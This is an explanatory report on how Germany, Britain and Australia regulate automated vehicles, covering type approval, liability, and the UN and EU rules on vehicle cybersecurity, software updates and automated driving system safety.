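# Automated driving law in Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom: approval, liability and cybersecurity

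## What the law must settle when no human is driving

Automated driving law governs vehicles that drive themselves on public roads for all or part of a journey. It determines how these vehicles are approved for the road, which company is responsible for how they drive, who compensates the people they injure and who must protect them from cyberattacks. Germany passed its first such rules in 2017. The British Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and Australian governments are still drafting their law. The three countries use the same engineering terms and draw on the same United Nations vehicle rules.

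### One driverless taxi trip

In September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began carrying public riders in Las Vegas without a driver. Las Vegas was its fourth new American city that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). An imaginary trip in such a taxi brings up most of the terms lawyers use.

When a rider enters a destination and a car arrives with nobody in the front, an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period, including the sensors, the computer that interprets their signals, and the programs that steer, brake, signal and choose gaps in traffic. The Australian Department of Infrastructure describes the driving task as the tactical and operational functions of running the vehicle. Choosing the destination is not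 one of these functions, so the rider is not driving.

The taxi works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its engineers designed it. For this taxi, that might be a mapped part of the city, on roads below a certain speed limit, in dry weather or light rain. Suppose a dust storm comes up during a trip and the sensors lose range, leaving the car at the edge of its domain with nobody on board to take the wheel. The car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre: it slows, pulls over to the kerb and stops. A stationary car can still be a hazard, which is one argument for the rule in both Germany and Britain that someone outside a driverless vehicle must oversee it.

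The industry grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) using J3016, a standard set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to Level 2 a person is driving, however much the car helps. This includes Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", despite its name. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reports that, by Tesla's count, its cars have covered more than 160 million kilometres with the system in Australia and New Zealand, and that the people in them must still actively supervise the car. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3 a person must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within its limits, so the taxi is a Level 4 vehicle. Level 5 has no such limits, and nobody sells it.

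The dust storm would have gone differently in a Level 3 car. Suppose one is driving itself down a motorway while its owner reads. The car flashes and sounds a warning, and the owner takes the wheel. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that UN Regulation 157, the international rule for one such motorway system, gives the owner at least ten seconds to take over, and that the car brings itself to a safe stop only if nobody responds.

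Remote help makes a vehicle's automation level harder to determine. If the taxi gets stuck behind an obstruction, an employee in a control room might steer it past, which is remote driving, or send instructions for the ADS to carry out, which is remote assistance. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) classifies a vehicle that depends on remote driving as Level 3 and one that needs only remote assistance as Level 4.

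Two details of the scale matter more in court than in engineering. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 4 in a car park and at Level 2 on the street outside. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and is driving negligently.

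### Rules written for a person at the wheel

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) state that in Britain, drivers of ordinary cars must obey traffic rules and keep watching the road even while an assistance system is steering. Germany and Australia start from much the same position. Legislators then built nearly all their other rules around the driver.

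Licensing rules and driving offences assume a human driver. A driving licence certifies that a person has passed a test and is medically fit to drive, and British law adds limits on alcohol and drugs. These requirements cannot apply when nobody is driving. If a driverless taxi runs a red light, a police officer has nobody to fine and no licence to endorse. If somebody dies, there is nobody to prosecute for dangerous driving, because neither the rider nor an engineer who wrote part of the software two years earlier was driving.

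The problem for insurance is less obvious. British motor insurers have traditionally paid out because the driver they insured was liable for driving carelessly. Without a driver, an injured pedestrian would have to claim against the software maker instead, which is likely to be slower and to need expert evidence. Parliament anticipated this, and in 2018 it made insurers liable for crashes that automated vehicles cause.

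Drivers also have duties that have little to do with steering. They must see that the load is secure, that the children are wearing seat belts and that the car is roadworthy. Once the driver is gone, somebody else has to take over these duties.

Even the technical rules for vehicles are written for vehicles with a seat, a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla's Cybercab has no wheel or pedals, and in October 2026 the company was touring it around its Australian showrooms but could not test it on Australian roads. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules amended around ninety existing regulations so they still work for automated vehicles, including future designs without driver controls, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reported.

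On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in London in cars that software drives, but every car has a person in the driver's seat. Popa (2026) argued in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the reason is legal. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, and that older regime requires a licensed driver to occupy the seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey. In May Britain had introduced a permit that allows trials with the seat empty, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

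### The four questions

A legislature that wants driverless vehicles has to replace the driver's role in the law. In Germany, Britain and Australia, this means settling four questions: who approves the vehicle and its driving system, which company is responsible for how it drives, who pays when it hurts someone, and who must protect it from cyberattacks.

The first part of approval is type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before sale and certifies that it meets technical rules on safety, security and environmental performance. The manufacturer may then sell every car that matches the model. This suits brakes and headlamps, which change little after the car leaves the factory. It suits a driving system less well, because the manufacturer has to update the software as traffic rules change and researchers find new security holes. After a few years, the car may drive quite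 differently from the one the authority approved.

The other half is in-use regulation, the supervision of vehicles and companies after the vehicles are on the road. Under the British scheme, a regulator will check that automated vehicles continue to drive safely and legally. It will be able to issue compliance notices and fines, and to suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. Authorisation is separate from type approval, which certifies the machine. It is the decision that the vehicle can drive itself, and it moves legal responsibility away from the person inside. Australian officials also distinguish between regulation before and after a vehicle reaches the road. They call the first stage "first provision" to the market, which falls under an existing federal act of 2018, and the second "in-service" safety, which will fall under the planned law. The Australian states keep their own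 road rules, registration and insurance. Most have copied model rules drafted with only Levels 0 to 2 in mind, according to the National Transport Commission, which is leading the reform.

Britain and Australia have settled on making one company legally responsible for how each automated vehicle drives. This company is the authorised self-driving entity in the British Act and the Automated Driving System Entity in the Australian plans. German law divides the duties among the manufacturer, the keeper (the person or firm that runs the vehicle at its own expense) and a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside.

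Compensation can rest on any of three kinds of liability. Under fault liability, the injured person must show that somebody's carelessness caused the harm. Under liability without fault, a person pays because of a position they hold, such as keeper of a car in Germany, however careful they were. Under product liability, the producer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the injured person must prove the defect but not carelessness. The kind of liability affects how much a pedestrian hit by the taxi must find out about its software before anyone pays them.

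Cybersecurity is the newest of the four issues. A fleet of driverless taxis runs the same software and receives updates over a network, so a single flaw could expose every vehicle at once. UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, and UN Regulation 156, on software updates, are the common starting point for all three countries. Criminal law also needed updating. Britain's vehicle-tampering offence has covered self-driving equipment and the software stored in it only since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*.

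### How a rule from Geneva becomes national law

Most of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which works under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe in Geneva. The forum maintains the regulations attached to a 1958 international agreement. Under the agreement's system of mutual recognition, countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals under it, so a manufacturer can obtain approval once and sell in many markets. In June 2026 the forum adopted its first regulation for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), this came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed.

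The UN Treaty Collection lists sixty parties to the *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Harmonized Technical United Nations Regulations*, including Germany (signed in 1958, ratified in 1965), the United Kingdom (a party since 1963) and Australia (a party since 2000). Membership alone decides little, because a state can join without applying any of the regulations, and several have.

Germany applies the rules through the European Union. The EU's predecessor joined the agreement in 1998 and told the United Nations that its member states would from then on apply the regulations it had adopted as members of the bloc rather than as parties in their own right. The EU also takes a common position on the forum's votes. Before the June 2026 session, the Council of the EU had to settle its position on proposals that included the regulation on automated driving systems. Once the EU has accepted a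 regulation, Germany applies it as part of EU type approval. National authorities still grant the approvals, and in Germany this is done by the Federal Motor Transport Authority.

Britain once did the same and now runs its own copy of the EU type approval scheme, based on the EU's 2018 framework regulation, which the government amended for domestic use in 2022. Most of its technical requirements for cars are UN regulations. For the rest, the Department for Transport has an explicit presumption in favour of staying aligned with the EU, because manufacturers build for the wider European market.

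Of the three countries, Australia has kept the most distance from the UN vehicle regulations. When it joined the 1958 Agreement, it declared that no regulation would bind it until it gave further notice. At the forum's March 2025 session, its delegate said that Australia had begun applying some of them in December 2024, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1958 Agreement* (2025). Within Australia, vehicles are governed by national road vehicle standards, and the federal government is writing a new one that will adopt the UN regulation on automated driving systems. Until that standard takes effect, the regulation does not govern the design of cars for the Australian market.

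### Great Britain and the United Kingdom

The core of the 2024 Act, including its authorisation scheme, covers only Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales), so the scheme could not put a driverless taxi on the road in Belfast. Northern Ireland has its own road traffic laws, and the Act follows the territorial limits of the Road Traffic Act 1988. A few side provisions do apply in Northern Ireland, such as a change to consumer law that helps officials enforce the ban on misleading marketing of self-driving cars.

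Vehicle approval also differs between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, but for a different reason. Under the Windsor Framework, the agreement with the EU on Northern Ireland's trade after Brexit, vehicles in Northern Ireland need EU approvals, because different product rules on the two sides of the land border with Ireland would bring back border checks. A new model needs a British type approval to be sold in Glasgow but must meet the EU's requirements to be sold in Belfast.

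As of December 2026, Germany's law is in force. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, lists its main parts as acts of 2017 and 2021 and an ordinance of 2022. Britain's law is partly in force. Ministers are bringing the Act into force in stages, and the next stage, restrictions on marketing, applies from 7 January 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) described the wider framework as still in development. Australia has not yet enacted its law, though transport ministers have agreed to allow automated vehicles in selected places from 2027, and Tesla expects the full regime in 2029.

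## The UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates

UN Regulations 155 and 156 have been in force since January 2021, and neither is specific to automated driving. Regulation 155 applies to any car, bus, lorry, trailer or motorcycle with at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs something like the brakes or the door locks. Regulation 156 applies to vehicles that can receive software updates. A driverless taxi and a family hatchback with a mobile connection both have to meet the two regulations, but the taxi has no driver to intervene if an attacker reaches its controls. Neither regulation applies automatically in Australia.

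Suppose a hatchback's modem has its own SIM card and sends diagnostic data to the manufacturer, receives updates and lets the owner unlock the doors from a phone. Two years after the model goes on sale, a security researcher finds that the modem accepts some messages without checking who sent them. By then the manufacturer has passed an audit of its processes, and the car has passed an examination.

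### The audit of the manufacturer

A manufacturer that passes the audit receives a Certificate of Compliance for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities through which it handles cyber risk to its vehicles. The consolidated text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to show how it finds, rates and deals with risks and checks that the remedies work. The manufacturer must also have processes for testing vehicles, keeping the risk assessment current, detecting and responding to attacks, and supplying data to investigate them.

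The processes must cover development, production and a "post-production phase", which ends only when no vehicle of the type is still running. If the hatchback sells for seven years and the last cars stay in use for another twenty, the manufacturer has to monitor their cybersecurity for all 27 years.

The hatchback's maker probably bought the modem from a supplier. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155. The supplier therefore has no certificate of its own. The manufacturer must identify which suppliers could introduce a risk and pass security requirements down to them, usually by contract. A supplier with several customers may have to meet different requirements for each.

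Each country appoints an authority to do the audit, either directly or through a technical service, a testing organisation that works for it. In Britain the manufacturer submits its management system to the Vehicle Certification Agency, which also interviews the people involved. The manufacturer signs a declaration that it has the required processes and will maintain them.

The certificate lasts three years at most. The authority can check the company at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. Under Regulation 155, the expiry or withdrawal of a certificate counts as a change to the approval of every vehicle type that relied on it, and the authority may withdraw those approvals too.

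### The examination of the car

A manufacturer with a valid certificate can apply for approval of a vehicle type. The main document is an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the car's critical parts, their connections to each other and any outside systems they communicate with. For the hatchback's modem, the assessment covers the unit itself, its link to the car's internal network and the manufacturer's servers it connects to.

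Annex 5 of the Regulation gives the manufacturer a list of threats under seven headings, including attacks on its servers and communication channels, tampering with updates, and deception of staff. Specific entries include forged satellite-positioning messages, a magnet held against a gearbox sensor and developer passwords left in place by mistake. The annex then matches the threats with countermeasures. For example, if an attacker could inject code through a communication channel, the vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are genuine and unaltered. The manufacturer must apply every listed measure that is relevant to a risk it has found. If a measure is irrelevant or too weak, the manufacturer must find another.

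Some countermeasures are stricter than others. The vehicle "shall" verify incoming messages, but measures to detect malicious messages already inside its network only "should be considered". An attacker who gets past the modem may therefore face weaker defences. The few rules on technology are also loose. For example, encryption must follow consensus standards unless the manufacturer can justify an alternative.

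The manufacturer must test the vehicle's defences before applying for approval. The authority then checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated as high in the manufacturer's assessment. This saves effort, but the examiners can miss a weak point if the manufacturer has underrated the risk. If the hatchback's engineers had rated forged messages to the modem as a minor risk, the examiners might never have tried to send one.

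The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any threat in the annex, left a known risk untreated, tested too little or supplied too little information. For cars first approved before 1 July 2024, a manufacturer that could show it was impossible to develop the model under a certified management system only had to show that it had adequately considered security during development.

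### When someone finds a flaw

The audit in section 7.2.2.2(g) of Regulation 155 covers the manufacturer's processes for detecting and responding to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and for checking whether existing defences still work. The monitoring must be continual and include cars that customers already own. The manufacturer must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers, especially regarding consent.

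In the example, the researcher emails the manufacturer about the modem. The security team reproduces the flaw and assesses how much damage an attacker could do with it. The annex lists possible effects, from effects on the safe operation of the vehicle down to software changes that make no practical difference. The team finds a configuration error in the gateway between the modem and the rest of the car. A forged message could therefore reach the network that carries steering commands, which makes the flaw a serious safety risk. The team also searches the logs for signs that anyone has already used it. Regulation 155 requires the car to support this kind of forensic work.

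The manufacturer must then deal with the flaw "within a reasonable timeframe", but the Regulation does not specify a number of days. Under section 7.4, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant", include relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. The authority checks the report and can order the manufacturer to fix any defence that does not work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate.

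A manufacturer that finds no sign of an attack could argue that the modem flaw can wait for the annual report. An authority could reply that a flaw that gives access to the steering is clearly relevant enough to report at once. Regulation 155 does not settle this question, and it contains no duty to warn owners. German law sets stricter duties for driverless vehicles.

### Sending out the patch

The engineers now write software that makes the modem check a digital signature on every message. Regulation 156 governs how the manufacturer gets it into the cars. Its structure is much like that of Regulation 155, with an audit of the company's software update management system, a certificate that lasts up to three years, and an approval for the vehicle type. Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a copy of the original 2021 text, differs notably from Regulation 155 in that existing vehicle approvals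 stay valid if the manufacturer's update certificate expires.

Before releasing the patch, the manufacturer must identify the cars that need it and confirm that it is compatible with each car's last known hardware and software. It must also find out which other systems depend on the modem, test the new code, and protect the update against tampering before and during delivery, because a forged update could do far more harm than the original flaw.

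The rules also set requirements for the car itself. If an update fails partway through, the car must be able to return to the previous version or put itself into a safe state. It may start installing only if it has enough power to finish the update and to recover if the update fails. Where installation while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must make sure that nobody can drive the car until installation is finished. The owner must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable, and afterwards whether it worked. Some updates need a skilled step at the end, such as recalibrating a sensor, and these can go ahead only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process.

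The manufacturer then makes the first assessment of whether the updated car is still legally the one the authority approved. It must consider whether the update alters anything in the approval documents, whether the original test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. The signature check does not change steering or braking, so the approvals for those systems remain valid. If the patch affects the cybersecurity performance or documentation behind the Regulation 155 approval, the manufacturer must notify the authority that granted it. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or carry out a further assessment.

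If the engineers also rewrite the steering computer's software to ignore anything from the modem's side of the network, the original steering test results may no longer apply to the car. If so, the manufacturer has to ask the authority to extend the steering approval or issue a new one before it sends out the update.

Regulation 156 tracks such changes with an identifier called RXSWIN ("RX Software Identification Number"). The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so steering software approved under Regulation 79 has a different identifier from a motorway system approved under Regulation 157. When a software change leads to an extension or a new approval, the manufacturer must change the identifier. An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port and compare the identifier with the manufacturer's register, which lists the corresponding software versions. The modem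 patch alone would not change the steering identifier, but the rewritten steering software would require a new one.

The 2021 text made these identifiers optional. In November 2025 the World Forum adopted a revised version of Regulation 156, the 01 series, with no votes against, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Since 4 June 2026 it has bound every country that applies the Regulation, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and it makes the identifier compulsory for software updates after a vehicle's registration. Regulators are still working out the details. Under a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, manufacturers would need an identifier for each approval they assess during an update, unless they plan no updates for that system. A UN task force also considered extending the scheme to Regulation 155 but dropped the idea in mid-2026, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

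Finally, the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it might affect, which of those have type approval, and whether it asked an authority to approve the change. It must also record the configuration before and after the update, the cars targeted, and confirmation that the software passed its tests. If an updated car crashes years later, investigators should be able to find out which software the manufacturer sent it and why.

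### Why the rules test processes

Cybersecurity has no equivalent to stopping distance, which can be measured once on a track for every car with the same brakes. Attackers look for whatever a test left out, and a car that was hard to break into in 2026 may be easy to break into in 2031 even if no part has changed. A list of encryption methods fixed today would apply to cars that will still be on the road in the 2040s, and Annex 5 already treats outdated encryption as a threat. Rules about processes also cover things that a track test cannot, such as the manufacturer's servers and its contracts with suppliers.

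Industry standards fill in some of the detail. The Vehicle Certification Agency says that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. One clause of that standard covers how manufacturers and suppliers divide security work, which is directly relevant to a bought-in modem. The closest match for Regulation 156 is ISO 24089, on software update engineering, which non-binding UN guidance on the regulation refers to. Neither standard restores the fixed limits. iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* describes ISO 24089 as a common vocabulary and process framework that prescribes no specific technologies or tools.

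The main objection is that a company can have excellent processes on paper and still build an insecure modem. The vehicle tests are meant to catch this, but they cover only a sample. Words such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "reasonable" also leave much to the examiner's judgement. Under mutual recognition, one authority's leniency affects every country that applies the Regulation.

Regulation 155 has some safeguards against lenient examiners. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must share its methods and minimum performance levels with the other authorities through DETA, a secure UN database. The others have fourteen days to comment, and if the authorities cannot agree, a UN working party settles on a common interpretation. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), from Italy's Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, sets out the Italian methods, with separate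 procedures for certifying the company and approving the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs reports that DETA's managers plan to adapt the database to the guidelines on Regulation 155 in early 2027.

The argument for processes is strongest where technology changes quickly, as with encryption, and weaker for reporting and repair. A rule requiring manufacturers to report a dangerous flaw within a set number of days would not go out of date, and it would have settled the question about the hatchback's modem.

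Papers from the UN groups that maintain the regulations give some evidence of how the audits are working in practice. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the manufacturer and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with both assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). The second authority had to rely on the first's judgement, whereas with a braking test it would matter little which authority did the measuring.

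Germany proposed that the same authority should always issue both the management system certificate and the vehicle approval. In April, Britain submitted a paper listing the difficulties: a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, many companies' approvals are spread across several authorities, and the ISO standards for quality and environmental management have no such rule. For the short term, the paper suggested letting authorities accept one another's certificates voluntarily. In May, Britain nevertheless joined France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in formally proposing the change (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155 and R156*, 2026). In September, three industry associations asked for a clarification that a firm converting an existing vehicle need not use the original manufacturer's authority (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2026).

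In a paper of May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany also questions the legal basis for manufacturers' duties that continue after production ends, and asks which authority they are owed to. It also raises the case of a manufacturer that closes down. If the hatchback's maker went bankrupt, there might be nobody left to watch for attacks or write the patch, and Regulation 155 names no successor. Britain has raised a different gap: the Regulation covers risks from suppliers but not from the companies that operate automated vehicles, whose control rooms an attacker could also break into.

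These papers show that regulators are finding problems in a new system. They contain little evidence on whether certified manufacturers build more secure cars. Judging that would require data on security flaws and attacks.

### Dates in the EU and Great Britain

In the EU, Regulation 155 has applied to new types of car, van, lorry and bus since 6 July 2022, and to existing models since 7 July 2024. Both dates were two years later for vehicles built in small series and for special-purpose vehicles. Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new types whose manufacturers send out updates that affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to all new types. Since 7 July 2026 it has also applied to every new vehicle built in a single stage if its manufacturer sends out such updates. For vehicles built in several stages, such as a van chassis on which a second company mounts a body, the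 date is 7 July 2029. Northern Ireland follows the EU's timetable.

Great Britain had to accept vehicles approved under both regulations once it chose to apply them, but it did not require manufacturers to obtain the approvals. The Department for Transport's consultation *GB type approval scheme* proposed making the approvals compulsory, with 1 February 2026 as the suggested starting date for new types. It estimated that costs would be negligible for companies that also sell in the EU, since most of them use the same models in both markets.

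The consultation drew 30 responses, 27 of them from organisations, including vehicle makers, suppliers, trade associations and insurers. Twenty-four respondents agreed that both regulations should be compulsory for passenger vehicles, and only one, a private individual, disagreed. Respondents were more divided on the dates. Thirteen accepted February 2026 for new types and eight did not. For all vehicles built in a single stage, seven supported the proposed date a year later and ten opposed it.

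Manufacturers needing the approvals for the first time called the timetable too ambitious. Some respondents also feared that the Vehicle Certification Agency would get a rush of applications just as British type approval became compulsory for existing models, and that manufacturers would be left with cars they could not sell. In its response of September 2025, the Department for Transport postponed the early dates by four months.

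| Vehicles in Great Britain | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 | First proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 1 February 2026 |
| All new vehicles built in one stage | 1 June 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 1 February 2027 |
| All new vehicles built in several stages | 1 June 2028 | 7 July 2029 | 1 February 2028 (155), 7 July 2029 (156) |
| Special-purpose vehicles, such as ambulances and motor caravans | 7 July 2029 | 7 July 2029 | Unchanged |

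The legislation came into force on 13 November 2025, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025) announced. Since June 2026, a manufacturer launching a new volume model in Great Britain has needed both approvals. It can still sell an older single-stage model without them until June 2027. New types of vehicle built in several stages are exempt from the 2026 date and only have to meet the later ones.

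In Great Britain, Regulation 155 does not apply to trailers, because the government considers the threat to them low. Small series models, which are limited to 250 or 500 units depending on the category, are also exempt, as are individually approved vehicles such as kit cars. Eighteen respondents supported each of the last two exemptions and four opposed each. Supporters mostly reasoned that the risk was minimal and the cost would fall on very few vehicles. Medium series models, with fewer than 1,500 units a year, have to comply.

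The exemption is easy to defend for a kit car but harder to defend for a small batch of driverless shuttles, which could carry thousands of passengers a week on identical software. Such a shuttle service would have to meet the separate security requirements of Britain's 2026 pilot scheme.

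## International rules for approving the driving system itself

Regulations 155 and 156 cover only a car's cybersecurity and software updates. Two newer regulations set standards for how well the software drives. The EU has had type approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted a UN regulation on automated driving systems (the UN ADS regulation), which is due to take effect at the end of January 2027. Under both, the manufacturer must show that its system is safe enough to sell and must keep reporting on it afterwards.

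### The EU rulebook of 2022

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally covered three uses: vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, "hub-to-hub" vehicles on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in a parking facility. A driverless taxi serving a mapped district belongs to the first group. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 motorway systems instead.

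The manufacturer must show that its vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", which the Regulation defines as a higher risk to passengers and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU accident data. A manufacturer can use another measure if it can justify it.

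The vehicle must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. It must recognise when it is reaching the edge of its operational design domain and then stop safely, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². If a risk to somebody's life is unavoidable, the Regulation bars the system from weighing people by their personal characteristics and from putting its passengers' lives above those of people outside.

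### What the vehicle must be able to avoid

The manufacturer works out which situations its vehicle could meet and sorts them into nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (rare or dangerous ones, such as low sun glaring into a camera) and failure scenarios (such as a broken sensor). The Regulation sets numerical requirements for some of these. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must not hit a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

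The rule for vehicles that cut in uses time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed. The automated vehicle must avoid the crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed and β is the vehicle's maximum deceleration, which the Regulation assumes to be 6 m/s². The system takes ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force.

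Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a car pulls in ahead of it at 20 km/h. The closing speed is 30 km/h, so the formula gives 0.94 seconds, or a gap of about eight metres. The taxi must avoid a crash if the gap is larger than this, but the Regulation allows for the possibility that it cannot if the gap is smaller. For a bus with standing passengers, who could fall if it braked hard, the assumed braking is only 2.4 m/s² and the gap doubles to about sixteen metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

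An approval authority cannot rely on simulation alone and must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests, where they fit the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in. These include a dummy pedestrian crossing the lane, a right turn across the path of a cyclist, and a manhole lid that the vehicle must not brake sharply for. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, angle and target, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the software to a known test. It also simulates faults in individual components to see how the system reacts.

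Nobody can test a vehicle in every combination of weather, road and traffic. The manufacturer must therefore convince the authority, with written evidence, that the vehicle can handle the untested conditions.

### The audit and the reports

The safety concept is a written argument describing the measures that keep the vehicle safe with and without a fault. The approval authority spot-checks whether the argument is logical and whether the engineers built what it describes. Some of the most detailed analysis is confidential and stays on the manufacturer's premises, where the authority can inspect it.

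The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes by which it finds and controls risks from the vehicle's first design to its scrapping. Like the cybersecurity certificate, it lasts at most three years, and a manufacturer that loses it can also lose its vehicle approvals. The auditors must know ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers dangers that arise even when everything works as designed, such as a car failing to recognise a pedestrian.

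After the sale, the manufacturer must report serious crashes that happen with the system engaged without delay. A crash is serious if somebody needs medical assistance, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds a threshold. The manufacturer has one month to report other problems that it needs to remedy, such as a vehicle driving outside its domain or failing to reach a safe stop. It must also send the authority an overall report every year showing, among other things, that the system performs on the road as expected from the approval assessment.

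Under the Regulation, once the authority is satisfied, it treats the remaining risk as acceptable for putting the vehicle on the road, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime.

### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

Fully automated vehicles reach the EU market through a small series scheme. It exempts them from certain type-approval rules on condition that no type exceeds 1,500 registrations a year across the EU. In 2022 the Commission said it would adopt requirements by July 2024 for approving these vehicles in unlimited numbers. It missed that date, and a robotaxi maker is still subject to the limit.

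The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), whose changes apply from 24 March 2026, begins to open the market with automated valet parking. According to its preamble, the technology is ready for large-scale production and it is now appropriate to lift the limit for this use first. The amendment therefore adds separate technical specifications for parking systems, which operate at very low speed. It also removes the requirement for these vehicles to have a manual driving mode, and extends the manufacturer's duty to control its suppliers to any organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the system. It contains no commitment to lift the limit for taxis, shuttles or lorries.

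### The UN ADS regulation

The June 2026 vote in Geneva produced two texts based on the same technical requirements. One is a UN regulation under the 1958 Agreement, and the other is a global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. Countries such as the United States can write the global technical regulation into their own law even though their manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, one reason for the vote was manufacturers' fear that different national rules would shut them out of some markets.

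Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation approved in the vote will enter into force as UN Regulation 185 unless more than a fifth of the sixty parties to the 1958 Agreement, meaning at least thirteen, object within six months. Any party can also give notice that it will not apply the regulation when it takes effect.

The regulation covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, the co-chair of its drafting group told the World Forum in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The list of contents in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the American road safety agency's notice about the draft twin regulation, supports this, since only one of its six items concerns how the vehicle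 drives.

**Driving performance.** The system must perform the whole driving task in ordinary traffic, in critical situations and after failures. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses UN Regulation 157 to explain that some requirements of this kind give a clear pass or fail in each test, while others are general, with no strict metric, and leave open how an examiner should evaluate them. The EU's cut-in formula is an example of the first kind. The manufacturer can meet the general requirements only by argument, supported by numbers where it has them.

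**User interaction.** According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the regulation distinguishes between features that need a person ready to take over and features that do not. Where a person is needed, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed amendments to the handover rules, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The present text could be misread as requiring the system to start handing over control whenever the user asks, even if the user is unfit to drive. One amendment would allow the system to start the handover only if it determines that the user is available to drive. Another would require the car to stop showing any film as soon as the handover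 begins.

As in the EU, an authority audits the company's safety management system. The European Commission has proposed additions for the regulation's next phase, including an emergency plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once and a division of duties between the manufacturer and the operator. This division matters when a taxi company buys vehicles from a carmaker, because someone has to keep the sensors clean and calibrated.

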